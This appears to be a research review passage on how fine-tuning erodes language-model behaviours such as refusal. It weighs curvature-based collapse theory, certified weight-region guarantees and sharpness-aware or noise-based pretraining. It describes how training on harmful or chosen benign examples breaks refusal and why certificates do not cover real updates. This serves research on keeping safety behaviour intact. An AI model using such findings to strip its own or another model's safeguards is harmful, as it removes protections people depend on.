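Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that an update can reach the sharp directions even if it starts out pointing away from them. They measure a behaviour by the average log-probability the model gives to a set of reference responses, and assume that the model reproduces the reference distribution exactly before the update. The gradient is then zero, and the curvature equals the Fisher information matrix, F, which measures how strongly small changes to the weights alter the model's output probabilities.

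Springer, Lee and colleagues first work out what would happen if fine-tuning moved the weights at random, and obtain the average-curvature formula given above. In a model with billions of weights, a random update would barely overlap with a few sharp directions, so it would do almost no harm. But other researchers have repeatedly found that fine-tuning on harmless data can break refusal within a hundred steps. Springer, Lee and colleagues conclude that real updates are not random in the relevant sense, and propose a three-part condition to explain why.

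- **Low-rank sensitivity.** A small number d of directions contain nearly all the curvature of the behaviour's loss. Each has a curvature of at least λ, and the curvatures in all other directions add up to no more than a small number ε.
- **Initial orthogonality.** The gradient of the new task has almost no component in those directions at the start. The component's length is at most ε.
- **Curvature coupling.** As training proceeds, the new task's gradient turns towards the sharp directions. The strength of this turning, weighted by the curvature there, is at least γ.

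The turning comes from the curvature of the new task's own loss. If training follows the gradient continuously for a time t, the weights move by

−t g + ½ t² H_new g + smaller terms

where g is the new task's gradient at the start and H_new is its Hessian. The first term can miss the sharp directions completely while the second points into them.

Two weights, x and y, are enough to show this. Suppose refusal depends only on y, and its loss is 500y², with a curvature of 1,000. The new task's loss is −x − 0.1xy, and both weights start at zero. At first only an increase in x lowers the new loss, so training changes only x. Once x is above zero, increasing y also lowers the new loss, so training starts to increase y. After a time t, x is about t and y is about 0.05t², so the refusal loss has risen by about 500 × (0.05t²)², or 1.25t⁴. The rise is 0.000125 at t = 0.1 and 0.002 at t = 0.2, sixteen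 times as much.

Springer, Lee and colleagues derive this fourth-power growth for the general case. Movement into the sharp directions grows with t², and damage grows with the square of that movement, so damage grows with t⁴. If the new gradient had overlapped with the sharp directions from the start, damage would have grown with t². Fourth-power growth is much slower at first and then accelerates, which could explain why refusal sometimes seems to hold for several steps and then collapse.

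### Gaps in the proof

The general result is weaker than the example, where the loss on refusals is exactly quadratic. For a real model the quadratic formula is approximate, and the proof allows for an error that grows with t³. When t is small, t³ is much larger than t⁴ (a hundred times as large at t = 0.01), so the lower bound on the damage can be negative, in which case it does not guarantee any damage. When t is large enough for the t⁴ term to exceed the error, the approximation may no longer hold.

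Fourth-power growth is still plausible in the ideal case, where the initial overlap is exactly zero and the loss is completely flat outside the sharp directions. But the size of the damage then also depends on how the model's output probabilities curve along the path of training. This curvature, which the constant γ leaves out, can partly or wholly cancel the effect.

A small initial overlap also adds a negative term proportional to εt to the lower bound on movement into the sharp directions, and this term outweighs the t² term early on. In the two-weight example, an overlap of 0.001 would make the bound useless until t reaches about 0.02. An extension of the proof lets the sharp directions rotate during training, which subtracts another t² term, so the result holds only if the coupling is strong enough to outweigh the rotation.

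Springer, Lee and colleagues call the loss of alignment structurally inevitable when their condition holds. But the third part of the condition assumes that training turns towards the sharp directions, which is what needs explaining. Whether a given update meets the condition has to be measured.

### The evidence for sharp directions and overlap

Springer, Lee and colleagues tested the first part of the condition on 100 safe responses. They computed the gradient for each response in each block of weights, compressed it to 4,096 numbers and built the Fisher matrix from the compressed gradients. Its eigenvalues fell off steeply. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, however many directions the behaviour depends on.

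Guo and colleagues provide a better comparison, since they used 100 examples each of refusals and science questions. In a Llama model that had not yet received their safety training, the largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals and 27% for science questions. In the second-to-last layer, the figures were 72% and 22%. Refusal does seem to depend on fewer directions than factual knowledge does.

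But the same measurements make "sharp" a doubtful description of an aligned model. Safety training lowered the largest eigenvalues about a hundredfold across most layers, so the model was at its flattest for refusal just before training on 100 harmless examples broke that behaviour. Afterwards, the largest eigenvalue for refusal in part of the last layer was 11.2 times as high as before, compared with 1.2 times for science questions. Guo and colleagues see this re-sharpening as the mechanism of the collapse, but it could equally be a symptom. They built their matrix from gradients of the log-probability of refusals, which are small when the model is almost certain to refuse and grow when it is not. Either way, low curvature before the update did not protect refusal here, and the curvature changed during the update.

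Guo and colleagues also chose 100 training examples whose gradients were least similar to those of harmful data. Models trained on them still complied with 53% to 55% of harmful requests, compared with 63% to 83% after training on random examples. This fits the idea that a harmless starting direction is not enough to preserve refusal, although nobody checked whether these gradients avoided refusal's sharp directions.

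In the main experiment of *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven datasets. They computed an overlap score for each update by multiplying the Fisher matrix by the update on both sides, which gives twice the quadratic estimate of the damage. When they trained all the weights, most of the datasets that made the models harmful had higher scores than the benign ones. The exception was a set of 100 ordinary instructions that other researchers had selected for their ability to break refusal. It raised Llama's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 on a five-point scale, but its overlap score was similar to those of the benign datasets.

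Computing these scores requires the finished update, so they are not forecasts. They also grow with the square of the update's length, so a dataset can score higher just by moving the weights further. Two of the other datasets the paper calls "seemingly benign" consist of bad medical advice and risky financial advice, so their overlap with harmful data is not very surprising.

With low-rank adapters, the scores showed no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer, Lee and colleagues suggest that adapters introduce new dominant directions that a Fisher matrix computed before the update misses. Some adapter updates did no measurable harm, so the loss of alignment, even if it is inevitable, can be too small to detect. Llama scored 1.11 before training and 1.10 after training on either dialogue summaries or mathematics.

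The experiments did not measure γ or follow the damage over time, so they do not test the fourth-power law. A rough test looks feasible for models of this size, although Springer, Lee and colleagues say that the necessary calculation takes too much compute. The turning term requires only the product of the new task's Hessian with a single vector, which two gradient calculations can approximate. It would also be useful to save the model at many points during fine-tuning and check whether doubling the training time multiplies the early damage by about 16, about 4, or neither.

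### When noise should rank behaviours correctly

A behaviour's multiplier is the curvature along the update divided by the average curvature. The damage is ½r² times the average curvature times the multiplier. A noise test measures only the average curvature, so using it to predict damage assumes a multiplier of 1, which is right for a random update. The test can still rank behaviours correctly when the multipliers are large, as long as they are similar. In the worked example, the multiplier is about 9,000 for refusal and 1 for brevity, while the average curvatures differ by a factor of less than two, so the difference in multipliers determines which behaviour is damaged more.

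Noise tolerance should therefore predict survival best for updates that are close to random with respect to the behaviours. Simple rounding of the weights is probably one such update, since it is done without regard to what any behaviour depends on. This fits Wang and Bagci's finding that random damage predicts the order in which tasks fail under compression. Fine-tuning on data unrelated to any of the behaviours might also be close to random, if the run is short enough that the gradient's direction changes little.

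The perturbation test should predict retention worst when an update moves the weights strongly along directions that some behaviours depend on and barely along those that others depend on. Fine-tuning on harmful answers would move them along the directions that refusal depends on, and training on long memoranda would do the same for brevity. The targeted behaviour would lose far more than its noise tolerance suggests, and the others could lose less.

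Comparisons between models should be easier than comparisons between behaviours. If two models have the same design and receive the same fine-tuning, the curvature along the update may be a similar multiple of the average curvature in both, and the model that tolerates more noise should then retain more. There is no such reason to expect this multiple to be similar for different behaviours in one model. A tester could reduce the problem by drawing the noise from the directions that earlier updates took. A certified bound over every direction would remove the need to guess the multiple, but it has to allow for the worst one.

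## Theory: guarantees that hold over a region of weights

A guarantee is a proof that a behaviour's score stays above some level throughout a region of weights around the trained model. Any update that stays inside the region keeps the score above that level, whatever data or training method produced it. The region covers every direction, so there is no need to predict which one an update will take. Randomised smoothing derives such a region from the results of a noise test. The method of locally invariant domains instead calculates the worst output that any weights in the region could give. Neither method has yet produced a region big enough for ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model.

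### The smoothing bound

Smoothing a score means replacing it with its average over random noise. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) used noise on a classifier's input to prove that the smoothed classifier withstands any change to the input up to a certain length. Chen and colleagues apply the same mathematics to the weights. Let h(θ) be the average score E[S(θ + ε)], which they also use to define a σ-basin. For any update δ,

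h(θ + δ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(h(θ)) − ‖δ‖ ÷ σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

In the worked example, Qwen2.5-7B refuses at least 90% of harmful requests on average under noise of σ = 0.003. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. An update of length 0.003 subtracts 1, which leaves 0.28 and gives a guaranteed score of Φ(0.28) = 0.61. An update of length 0.006 subtracts 2, which lowers the guaranteed score to 0.24.

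The formula describes the worst case for a given starting score and size of update, in which a flat boundary divides the weight space and the behaviour works on one side and fails on the other. If the weights are 1.28σ from the boundary, noise crosses it 10% of the time and the smoothed score is 0.9. An update that moves the weights σ straight towards the boundary leaves them 0.28σ away, so noise crosses it 39% of the time and the score falls to 0.61. Chen and colleagues also give a simpler but weaker bound, in which the smoothed score falls by at most 0.4 × ‖δ‖ ÷ σ. From a starting score of 0.9, it guarantees 0.50 after an update of length σ and 0.10 after one of length 2σ.

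The number of weights affects the length of the noise but does not appear in the bound. For Qwen2.5-7B's 7.6 billion weights, the noise has a length of about 260. (The figure of 251 given earlier assumes 7 billion.) Along any single direction, the noise typically moves the weights by only about 0.003, whereas an update moves them by its full length in one direction. The guarantee therefore covers only updates up to a few multiples of 0.003 in length, even though the model withstands noise whose length is about 87,000 times 0.003.

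### The noised model and the plain model

The bound applies to the smoothed score, the average score of copies of the model with noise added, but not to the plain updated model, which is what a developer would normally release. Nearly every draw of the noise has a length close to 260, so the smoothed score depends on models about that far from the updated weights and hardly at all on the updated model itself. In principle, an update could leave the plain model refusing nothing, and the bound would still hold.

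A developer would have to release a noised copy of the model to benefit from the guarantee. Chen and colleagues suggest drawing the noise once, and report that a single draw performs about as well as an average of many. Their formal result for a single draw assumes a limit on how steeply the score can change as the weights move, which a pass-or-fail score doesn't have because it jumps when an answer changes.

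This restriction matters less if the person running the test can add the noise. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) used the method to protect watermarks in image classifiers. The owner of a watermarked classifier trains it to give particular wrong or meaningless labels to a secret set of images, so that a stolen copy can be recognised. To test a suspect model, the owner adds noise to several copies of it and takes their median accuracy on the secret images. If 84% of noisy copies of the original model score at least 0.8, then after any change to the weights shorter than σ, at least half of the noisy copies of the changed model will too.

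Bansal and colleagues also trained the watermark under noise, raising σ from 0 to 1 within each pass through the data. In their tests, the watermark lasted longer than earlier watermarks even in the plain model, where the certificate does not apply. This is some evidence that noise tolerance predicts survival, but the experiments covered only one trained-in behaviour, and the proof does not explain the result.

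### The length of real updates

Chen and colleagues measured how far several kinds of training had moved the weights of 7-billion-parameter models. They put the edge of the guaranteed region at a weight change of length 0.01.

| Training | Length of the change | Multiple of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps on harmful examples | 0.071 | 7 |
| General instructions (Alpaca), low learning rate | 0.25 | 25 |
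| General instructions (Alpaca), higher learning rate | 3.14 | 314 |
| From the Qwen2.5-7B base model to the chat model | 25.98 | 2,598 |
| From the chat model to its official long-context version | 152.06 | 15,206 |
| From Qwen2.5-Math-7B to DeepSeek's distilled model | 358.99 | 35,899 |

All of these changes fall outside the guaranteed region. For the shortest, a smoothed score of 0.9 gives a guaranteed score that is zero to more than a hundred decimal places. Placing the region's edge at a distance of 0.01 is already generous, since the guaranteed score there is only 0.02. If σ was 0.03, the paper's other figure, the guarantee would extend ten times as far, and the guaranteed score would be 0.14 after the shortest update and practically zero after the others.

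Chen and colleagues conclude that common fine-tuning stays within the basin, whose size they take to be the length of the noise. By their own figures, the DeepSeek model is an exception, because its update has length 359 and the noise has length 251. An update shorter than the noise can also break a behaviour. They report that training on the harmful examples, the shortest update in the table, quickly broke refusal.

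A better noise test would not extend the guarantee by much. If a model passed all 100,000 samples, the standard calculation would show with 99% confidence that its smoothed score was above 0.99995, but the guaranteed score would still fall to one half at an update length of about 0.012. The guaranteed length grows in proportion to the noise level σ, but the model has to keep working under that noise. With a starting score of 0.9, σ would have to be about 2.45 to guarantee a score of one half after the Alpaca update of length 3.14, and the same model's coding score is already zero at σ = 0.006.

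Chen and colleagues expect the gap to close as models grow, because larger models withstand more noise and their weights should need to change less to learn a new task. The basin of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion-parameter one. At that rate, models would have to become far larger to close the gap. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that, in current models, the guarantee does not yet cover the weight changes that useful learning requires.

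### Locally invariant domains

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, prove something about the plain model instead. A locally invariant domain is a connected region T of weight space that contains the current weights θ and satisfies

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

Here φ measures failure on an input x with correct answer y, and the average is over the inputs the model should handle. In this formula δ is the largest acceptable failure rate, not an update. For example, setting δ to 0.2 requires at least 80% accuracy.

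A region that contains only θ meets the definition but allows no learning, so the aim is to find the largest region. Since nobody can search over regions of every shape, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mainly use boxes, which give each weight its own lower and upper limit. They then have to check that every model in the box is accurate enough, without testing each one.

They do this with interval bound propagation. Starting from an input and the limits on the first layer's weights, it computes the lowest and highest value that each of the layer's outputs could take. It then repeats this for each later layer, using the previous layer's ranges as input. A classifier scores each possible answer and chooses the one with the highest score. If the lowest possible score for the correct answer is above the highest possible score for every other answer, every model in the box gets that example right.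 The calculation takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally.

The search for a large box has to balance its size against the accuracy requirement. It maximises

size of T + λ × (δ − bound on the failure rate)

and adjusts λ as it goes. While the bound is above δ, λ rises and pushes the limits inwards. Once the bound is below δ, λ falls and the box can grow. This is called a primal-dual method. It needs a score that changes smoothly, so the search uses the probability of the correct answer, and a final check uses true accuracy.

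In one run, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that left the most room to learn the next task appeared early. Later growth was mostly in weights that hardly affect the output, while the weights that mattered stayed almost fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore stop early and save several boxes along the way.

Keeping an update inside a box is easy. If a weight must stay between 0.20 and 0.30 and training moves it to 0.34, the developer sets it back to 0.30. This works with any training method, and the developer can protect several behaviours at once by keeping the weights inside all of their boxes. However, the model may not be able to learn the new task within these limits.

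### The finite-sample correction

A developer can check the box on a limited number of examples, but the definition concerns the average over all inputs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, supplies a safety margin. For failure rates, which lie between 0 and 1, the bound measured on N examples must be no higher than

δ − √(ln(1/β) ÷ 2N)

for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − β. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.039. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 20%, the measured bound must be 16.1% or less. With 100 examples it would have to be 7.8% or less. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also give a version based on Chebyshev's inequality, which uses the variance and usually requires a larger margin.

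The examples must be drawn independently from the same population as the inputs the guarantee is meant to cover. A certificate for refusing one collection of harmful requests does not extend to requests of a different kind. The examples for the final check should also not be used to choose the box, or the measured bound will tend to look better than it is. The paper asks for a held-out set, but its pseudocode uses the same data to train the model and to find the box.

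### Tests on classifiers

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ran four sets of experiments, and in only one of them did the guarantee cover a whole network.

| Experiment | Model | Weights that the later training could change |
|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST: five pairs of handwritten digits, learned in turn | Small network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer | All |
| Split-CIFAR: five pairs of photograph classes, learned in turn | ResNet18 | The classifier at the end |
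| Hate speech: one dataset, then another | Five commercial or open text-embedding models | A linear layer on top |
| Sentiment: English reviews, then other languages | Text-embedding models | A linear layer on top |

On Split-MNIST, every method designed to limit forgetting preserved accuracy on earlier digit pairs when the network was given the pair each image came from. When the network had to classify images among all the digits learned so far, average accuracy fell with each new pair. The boxes performed about as well as the other methods and also guaranteed a minimum accuracy. On Split-CIFAR, when the network had to sort animals from vehicles in every pair, the boxes gave consistently higher accuracy than the other methods, but their guaranteed minimum was lower than the accuracy those methods reached without a guarantee.

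An earlier method, from *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022), also limits each weight to an interval. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that these intervals often shrank to almost zero width, which left little room to learn new tasks.

Their own boxes could be restrictive too, though much less so when the developer already knew something about the next update. In a two-task version of Split-MNIST, a network confined to an ordinary box reached only 0.20 accuracy on the second task. Accuracy rose to 0.73 when the researchers used a sample of that task to choose which weights to leave free and froze the other 82.5%. Without such a sample, the best result was 0.39. These figures varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.25 for the improved versions.

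For hate speech, the researchers trained a linear layer on the Jigsaw dataset of toxic comments, found a box for it, and then trained it further on each of five other datasets. The guarantees for balanced accuracy (accuracy with each class weighted equally) on Jigsaw were high enough to be informative. Keeping the weights inside the box sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new data. The sentiment classifier also kept an informative guarantee on English. On other languages, some versions matched or beat elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks but provides no guarantees.

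In the two text experiments, the embedding models, which turned each passage into a list of numbers, never changed. The update affected only the layer that classified those numbers. The results therefore show that a developer can guarantee the behaviour of a small classifier attached to a language model, but not that refusal would survive fine-tuning of the language model itself.

### Why the bounds loosen with depth

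For one linear layer with fixed inputs, interval bounds are exact on each example. With more layers they overstate the danger, because interval arithmetic treats quantities that depend on the same value as if they varied independently. Suppose a hidden value h can lie between 0.9 and 1.1. The network gives the correct answer a score of 2h and the wrong one a score of 1.8h, so the correct answer always scores higher. The intervals are 1.8 to 2.2 for the correct answer and 1.62 to 1.98 for the wrong one. The check compares the correct answer's lowest score, 1.8, with the wrong answer's highest, 1.98, and fails. *BARRIER* (2026), which uses intervals to limit the side effects of removing information from a model, calls this loosening of the bounds over repeated steps the wrapping effect.

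The effect grows quickly in wide networks. Suppose each unit sums 1,000 inputs, with weights of magnitude about 0.03, and each input can be off by 0.01. Independent errors would mostly cancel, so the output would typically be off by about 0.01. Interval arithmetic has to allow for all the errors pushing in the same direction, which gives a bound of 0.3. That is 30 times the input error after one layer, and it would be 810,000 times after four such layers.

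Errors in the first layer pass through every later layer, so the search can give early weights only very narrow limits. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that in deep networks the early layers may become effectively frozen, leaving only the last few able to change, whereas ordinary fine-tuning of a language model changes weights throughout its depth. Their version of interval propagation also assumes that each unit's output never falls as its input rises, which is untrue of some functions common in language models, such as SiLU. Researchers can adapt the method to handle these functions, but the limits on early layers in deep networks would still be very narrow.

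### SafeAdapt and agents in small worlds

In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) extend the method to reinforcement learning, where a network called a policy chooses actions. They assume that someone can label every action that might lead directly to an unsafe state. From these labels they list every state in which at least one action is unsafe, and find a box of weights within which the policy chooses a safe action in every listed state. Because the list is complete, they need no finite-sample correction, and the guarantee is certain instead of probabilistic.

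The search requires the total probability of the safe actions to exceed M ÷ (1 + M), where M is the largest number of safe actions in any listed state. If M is 2, the threshold is two thirds, so at least one safe action must have a probability above one third and every unsafe action must have a probability below one third. The most probable action is therefore safe. This works only if the policy always takes its most probable action, the world has a finite number of states, every listed state has at least one safe action, and the original policy passes the test.

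Anisimov and colleagues tried this in Frozen Lake, a grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. They trained policies on one map and retrained them on another with the holes in different places. Each result below is an average over repeated runs.

| Map and retraining method | Risky states on the old map where the policy acts safely | Safe episodes on the old map | Success on the new map |
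|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4, no limits | 0.88 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 4 × 4, EWC | 0.94 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 4 × 4, SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 × 8, no limits | 0.49 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 × 8, EWC | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 8 × 8, SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

SafeAdapt kept the agent perfectly safe on the old map, as the proof guarantees, with slightly worse performance on the larger new one. The proof did not guarantee that the retrained agent would still reach the old goal, though it did so in nine of ten runs on the 4 × 4 map. The task was fairly easy for the method because the policy's input identified the map. Anisimov and colleagues expect the certified boxes to become more conservative with larger networks and more complex worlds.

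### Guarantees and predictions

A behaviour survives at the guaranteed level if an update stays inside the certified region, but it may survive or fail if the update leaves that region. The official long-context version of Qwen2.5-7B is about 15,000 times as far from the original as the edge of the smoothing guarantee. Yet Chen and colleagues found that, along the direction of that update, refusal held up about as well as it did under random noise. Anisimov and colleagues found something similar in their second game, where an agent must collect apples and avoid poisoned ones. After retraining without limits, the policy would have acted unsafely in 7% of the risky states on the old layout, but it never reached those states, and all its episodes there were safe.

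The region also has to be defined by the behaviour. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) proves that its training method keeps the weights in a region where a released 4-bit file stays exactly the same. This protects a file that others have already tested and approved, but the model can still learn and forget while the file stays the same, and the paper uses measurements to determine how much.

The smoothing bound ranks behaviours in the same order as the noise test it is based on, because with σ and the length of the update fixed, a higher smoothed score always gives a higher guaranteed score. If refusal has a smoothed score of 0.95 and brevity 0.90, their guaranteed scores after an update of length 0.003 are 0.74 and 0.61. The actual smoothed scores could then be 0.75 for refusal and 0.90 for brevity without violating either guarantee, so refusal could lose more than brevity despite its stronger guarantee.

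## Experiments that make pretrained models more or less sensitive

Several groups have changed how they pretrain language models, then measured the damage from random weight noise and the forgetting during fine-tuning. Recipes that reduced one usually reduced the other. Researchers disagree about whether longer pretraining makes models more or less sensitive.

### Longer pretraining

Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text (a token is a word or part of a word). They lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run, so the models differed in training length but not in final learning rate. They then added noise to the weights of some copies and fine-tuned others on mathematics, code, question answering or text classification.

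Both the noise and the fine-tuning did more harm to the models that had trained longer. Measuring the harm by perplexity on web text cannot explain this, because the same rise in loss adds less perplexity to a better model. A rise of 0.1 in loss adds about 4.2 to a perplexity of 40 and about 3.2 to a perplexity of 30.

Longer pretraining also improves the undamaged model, and at first this gain outweighs the extra damage. Beyond some point the damage grows faster than the gain, and a model with more pretraining ends up worse after fine-tuning than one with less. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. More noise or a higher fine-tuning learning rate makes this point come earlier. A lower rate can delay it, but the model may then learn the new task less well. Long pretraining eventually worsened web-text perplexity after fine-tuning on four of six datasets, even with the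 learning rate that worked best for each new task.

Springer and colleagues found the same effect in OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights whose developers released copies saved during pretraining. After fine-tuning on conversations with an assistant, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on following instructions and about 2% lower on science questions than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Before fine-tuning, the longer-trained copy had been better. The effect depended on the ability tested. When they trained OLMo-1B to handle images, its scores on images kept improving with longer pretraining, but its scores on everyday physical reasoning got worse.

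A 7-billion-weight OLMo model showed no such effect up to 3 trillion tokens, but larger models may still be susceptible with more training. Three trillion tokens is about 3,000 per weight for the smaller model and only about 430 for the larger one, which would need about 16 trillion to match the smaller model's ratio at 2.3 trillion. Unlike the small-model experiments, the OLMo-1B comparison doesn't separate the effect of more training from that of a lower learning rate. Its copies come from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the 3-trillion-token copy had both.

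### A small network in which both kinds of damage grow

Springer and colleagues explain the pattern with a two-layer linear network that learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the loss by s². But the feature's weights in each layer then multiply the noise in the other layer, which adds 2dγ²s to the noisy network's loss, where d is the network's width and γ is the standard deviation of the noise.

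With a width of 100 and γ = 0.05, learning a feature of strength s adds 0.5s in noise damage. A feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4 and adds 1 in damage, so learning it still helps the noisy network. A feature of strength 0.3 lowers the loss by 0.09 and adds 0.15 in damage, so the noisy network would do better without it.

Fine-tuning that changes a feature's strength from s to s′ raises the old loss by about (s − s′)². A feature the network never learned stays at zero during fine-tuning, so the network cannot forget it. Longer training teaches the network more features, which both noise and fine-tuning can then damage. In this network, noise tolerance and retention fall together because both depend on how many features the network has learned, and neither causes the other.

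The same formulas show how a noise test can wrongly predict which of a network's features fine-tuning will change. Suppose the network has learned two features, of strengths 2 and 1, and a new task needs strengths of 2 and 3. Noise does twice as much damage through the first feature as through the second. But fine-tuning leaves the first feature unchanged and changes the second, which adds about 4 to the loss on the old task.

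### Sharpness-aware pretraining

Watts and colleagues tried to make models less sensitive with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low throughout a small surrounding region. Finding the worst point in that region at every step would take too much compute, so SAM approximates it:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current weights.
2. Move the weights a short distance ρ uphill along that gradient.
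3. Compute the gradient again at the new point.
4. Return to the original weights and take a training step with the second gradient.

The move uphill increases the gradient most in directions of high curvature, so SAM corrects those directions more strongly than ordinary training does. It computes two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the compute needed for training. Earlier theoretical work suggests that, with small batches, SAM mainly lowers the trace of the Hessian, so it should directly improve noise tolerance.

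The experiments involved over 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs. Watts and colleagues pretrained models with 20, 60 or 150 million weights on 4 billion to 192 billion tokens, using either SAM or AdamW, a standard version of Adam. They then fine-tuned the models on five datasets, covering code, mathematics, instructions and music, at many learning rates. They compared forgetting between models that had learned the new data equally well, because a model can forget less by learning less.

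In the 60-million-weight models with the most pretraining, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 if the model had been pretrained with AdamW and 0.1 if it had been pretrained with SAM, which is 80% less. SAM helped most with code and music and least with instructions, perhaps because the instructions were more like the pretraining text. Its advantage grew with the amount of pretraining. SAM also helped when the models were fine-tuned with elastic weight consolidation, which already limits forgetting.

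Watts and colleagues compared SAM and AdamW models with the same pretraining loss to test whether SAM helped only by slowing training, which would have kept the models from reaching the fragile late stage. The SAM models still forgot less. On three of the datasets, the AdamW models began to forget more once their pretraining loss had fallen to about 3.43, but the SAM models did not.

Two simpler changes also reduced forgetting: raising the peak learning rate during pretraining and shortening the annealing phase, the final part of training in which the learning rate falls. Annealing over the last 5% of training, the shortest period tried, gave the least forgetting, although 20% gave the best pretraining loss.

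All three changes also reduced the damage from random noise scaled to each layer's norm and from 4-bit quantisation. With 24 billion tokens of pretraining, SAM cut the loss increase caused by quantisation from 0.14 to 0.08. This is good evidence that a noise test can rank pretraining recipes by how much the resulting models forget. But Watts and colleagues show the trends side by side and don't calculate how accurately noise damage would have predicted forgetting in each run.

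### Results at one billion weights

Using SAM only during annealing kept much of the benefit and added about 10% to the training compute. Watts and colleagues tried this on OLMo-2-1B, which had been trained on 4 trillion tokens. They trained two copies on 50 billion more tokens, one with AdamW and one with SAM. Across ten tests, the AdamW copy averaged 43.2 and the SAM copy 42.9. They then fine-tuned or quantised both copies.

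| Later change | Reduction in lost test performance with SAM |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on MetaMath (mathematics) | 31% |
| Fine-tuning on StackMathQA (mathematics) | 22% |
| Fine-tuning on Tülu-3 (instructions) | 35% |
| Fine-tuning on MusicPile (music) | None |
| 4-bit quantisation | 40% |

The MusicPile result is less certain than the others. Watts and colleagues report in their results that SAM made the model more robust on all four fine-tuning datasets, but they conclude that it did not reduce forgetting on MusicPile. Music was among the datasets where SAM helped the small models most, so a gain in one setting may not carry over to another.

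SAM's advantage under quantisation comes mostly from one test, GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Quantisation lowered the AdamW copy's average score from 43.2 to 38.9, while the quantised SAM copy averaged 40.6. On GSM8K, the AdamW copy fell from 44.0 to 21.6 and the SAM copy from 42.5 to 35.2. On the other nine tests, the average loss, measured from the AdamW copy's starting scores, was 2.3 points for AdamW and 1.9 for SAM, only 17% less.

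### Curvature along the update

Watts and colleagues checked whether flatness could explain the results. For 60-million-weight models fine-tuned on code, they used the quadratic approximation to predict how much each finished update would raise pretraining loss, then compared the prediction with the actual rise. The two were close after short pretraining and for low fine-tuning learning rates, but the approximation increasingly overestimated the rise as pretraining got longer or the fine-tuning learning rate got higher. It was also more accurate for SAM models than for AdamW models, and most accurate at high peak learning rates. It therefore worked worst for AdamW models with long pretraining, which forgot the most.

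They also measured the curvature of the pretraining loss in the direction of each update. The curvature grew with longer pretraining, but more slowly with SAM than with AdamW, and it was lower in models pretrained at a higher peak learning rate. This is more direct evidence than a noise test because it is measured along the direction the weights actually moved.

Watts and colleagues conclude that the models forget less because their loss is flatter along the update, not because the updates are shorter. Lower curvature alone cannot establish this, since damage also depends on the squared length of the update. Each model also had its own update, so the measured curvature depends on both the model and the fine-tuning.

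### A GPT-2 trained under noise

Chen and colleagues pretrained a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights on web text, training it directly to withstand noise in its weights. At each step, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights, computed the gradient for the noisy model, and applied it to the original weights.

After 300,000 steps, the noise-trained model had a slightly higher loss on web text than an AdamW model (2.97 compared with 2.94). Fine-tuning both on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, raised the loss on web text by 0.40 in the noise-trained model and by 0.55 in the AdamW model, so noise training reduced forgetting by about 27%. In a related comparison, a noise-trained model learned the instructions about as quickly as an AdamW model.

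In a shorter experiment of 40,000 steps, they compared noise training with AdamW, SAM and continuous dropout, which multiplies the signals inside the network by random factors during training. They then measured the loss on the original web text under noise and at various distances along fine-tuning. The table gives the rise in loss under noise with a standard deviation of 0.025 (a length of about 280) and after updates of length 1.1.

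| Pretraining method | Random noise | Code update | Web-text update (C4) | Mathematics update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, strength 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Noise training | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Dropout, strength 0.1 | 0.39 | 3.99 | 3.67 | 1.19 |
| SAM, radius 1.0 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| SAM, radius 0.1 | 0.98 | 1.16 | 2.23 | 0.58 |
| AdamW | 1.57 | 1.99 | 1.85 | 1.22 |

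Chen and colleagues describe a strict correspondence between noise damage and forgetting, but it is much looser in these figures. Noise training did well on both measures. SAM with a radius of 1.0 ranked only fourth under noise but forgot least after all three updates. The noise test failed worse on weak dropout, which cut noise damage to a quarter of AdamW's but about doubled forgetting after the code and web-text updates. Across the six models, the rank correlation between noise damage and forgetting is 0.31 for code, 0.26 for web text and 0.49 for mathematics. Six models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but a reliable predictor should have produced higher correlations than these.

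The table leaves out Alpaca because AdamW's reported losses on it are almost identical to its losses under noise, which may be an error. It uses a short distance because some losses at longer distances are above 10.8, the loss from giving every token in GPT-2's vocabulary equal probability. Noise training has the smallest rise in loss after the longest updates, but models that badly damaged are weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning.

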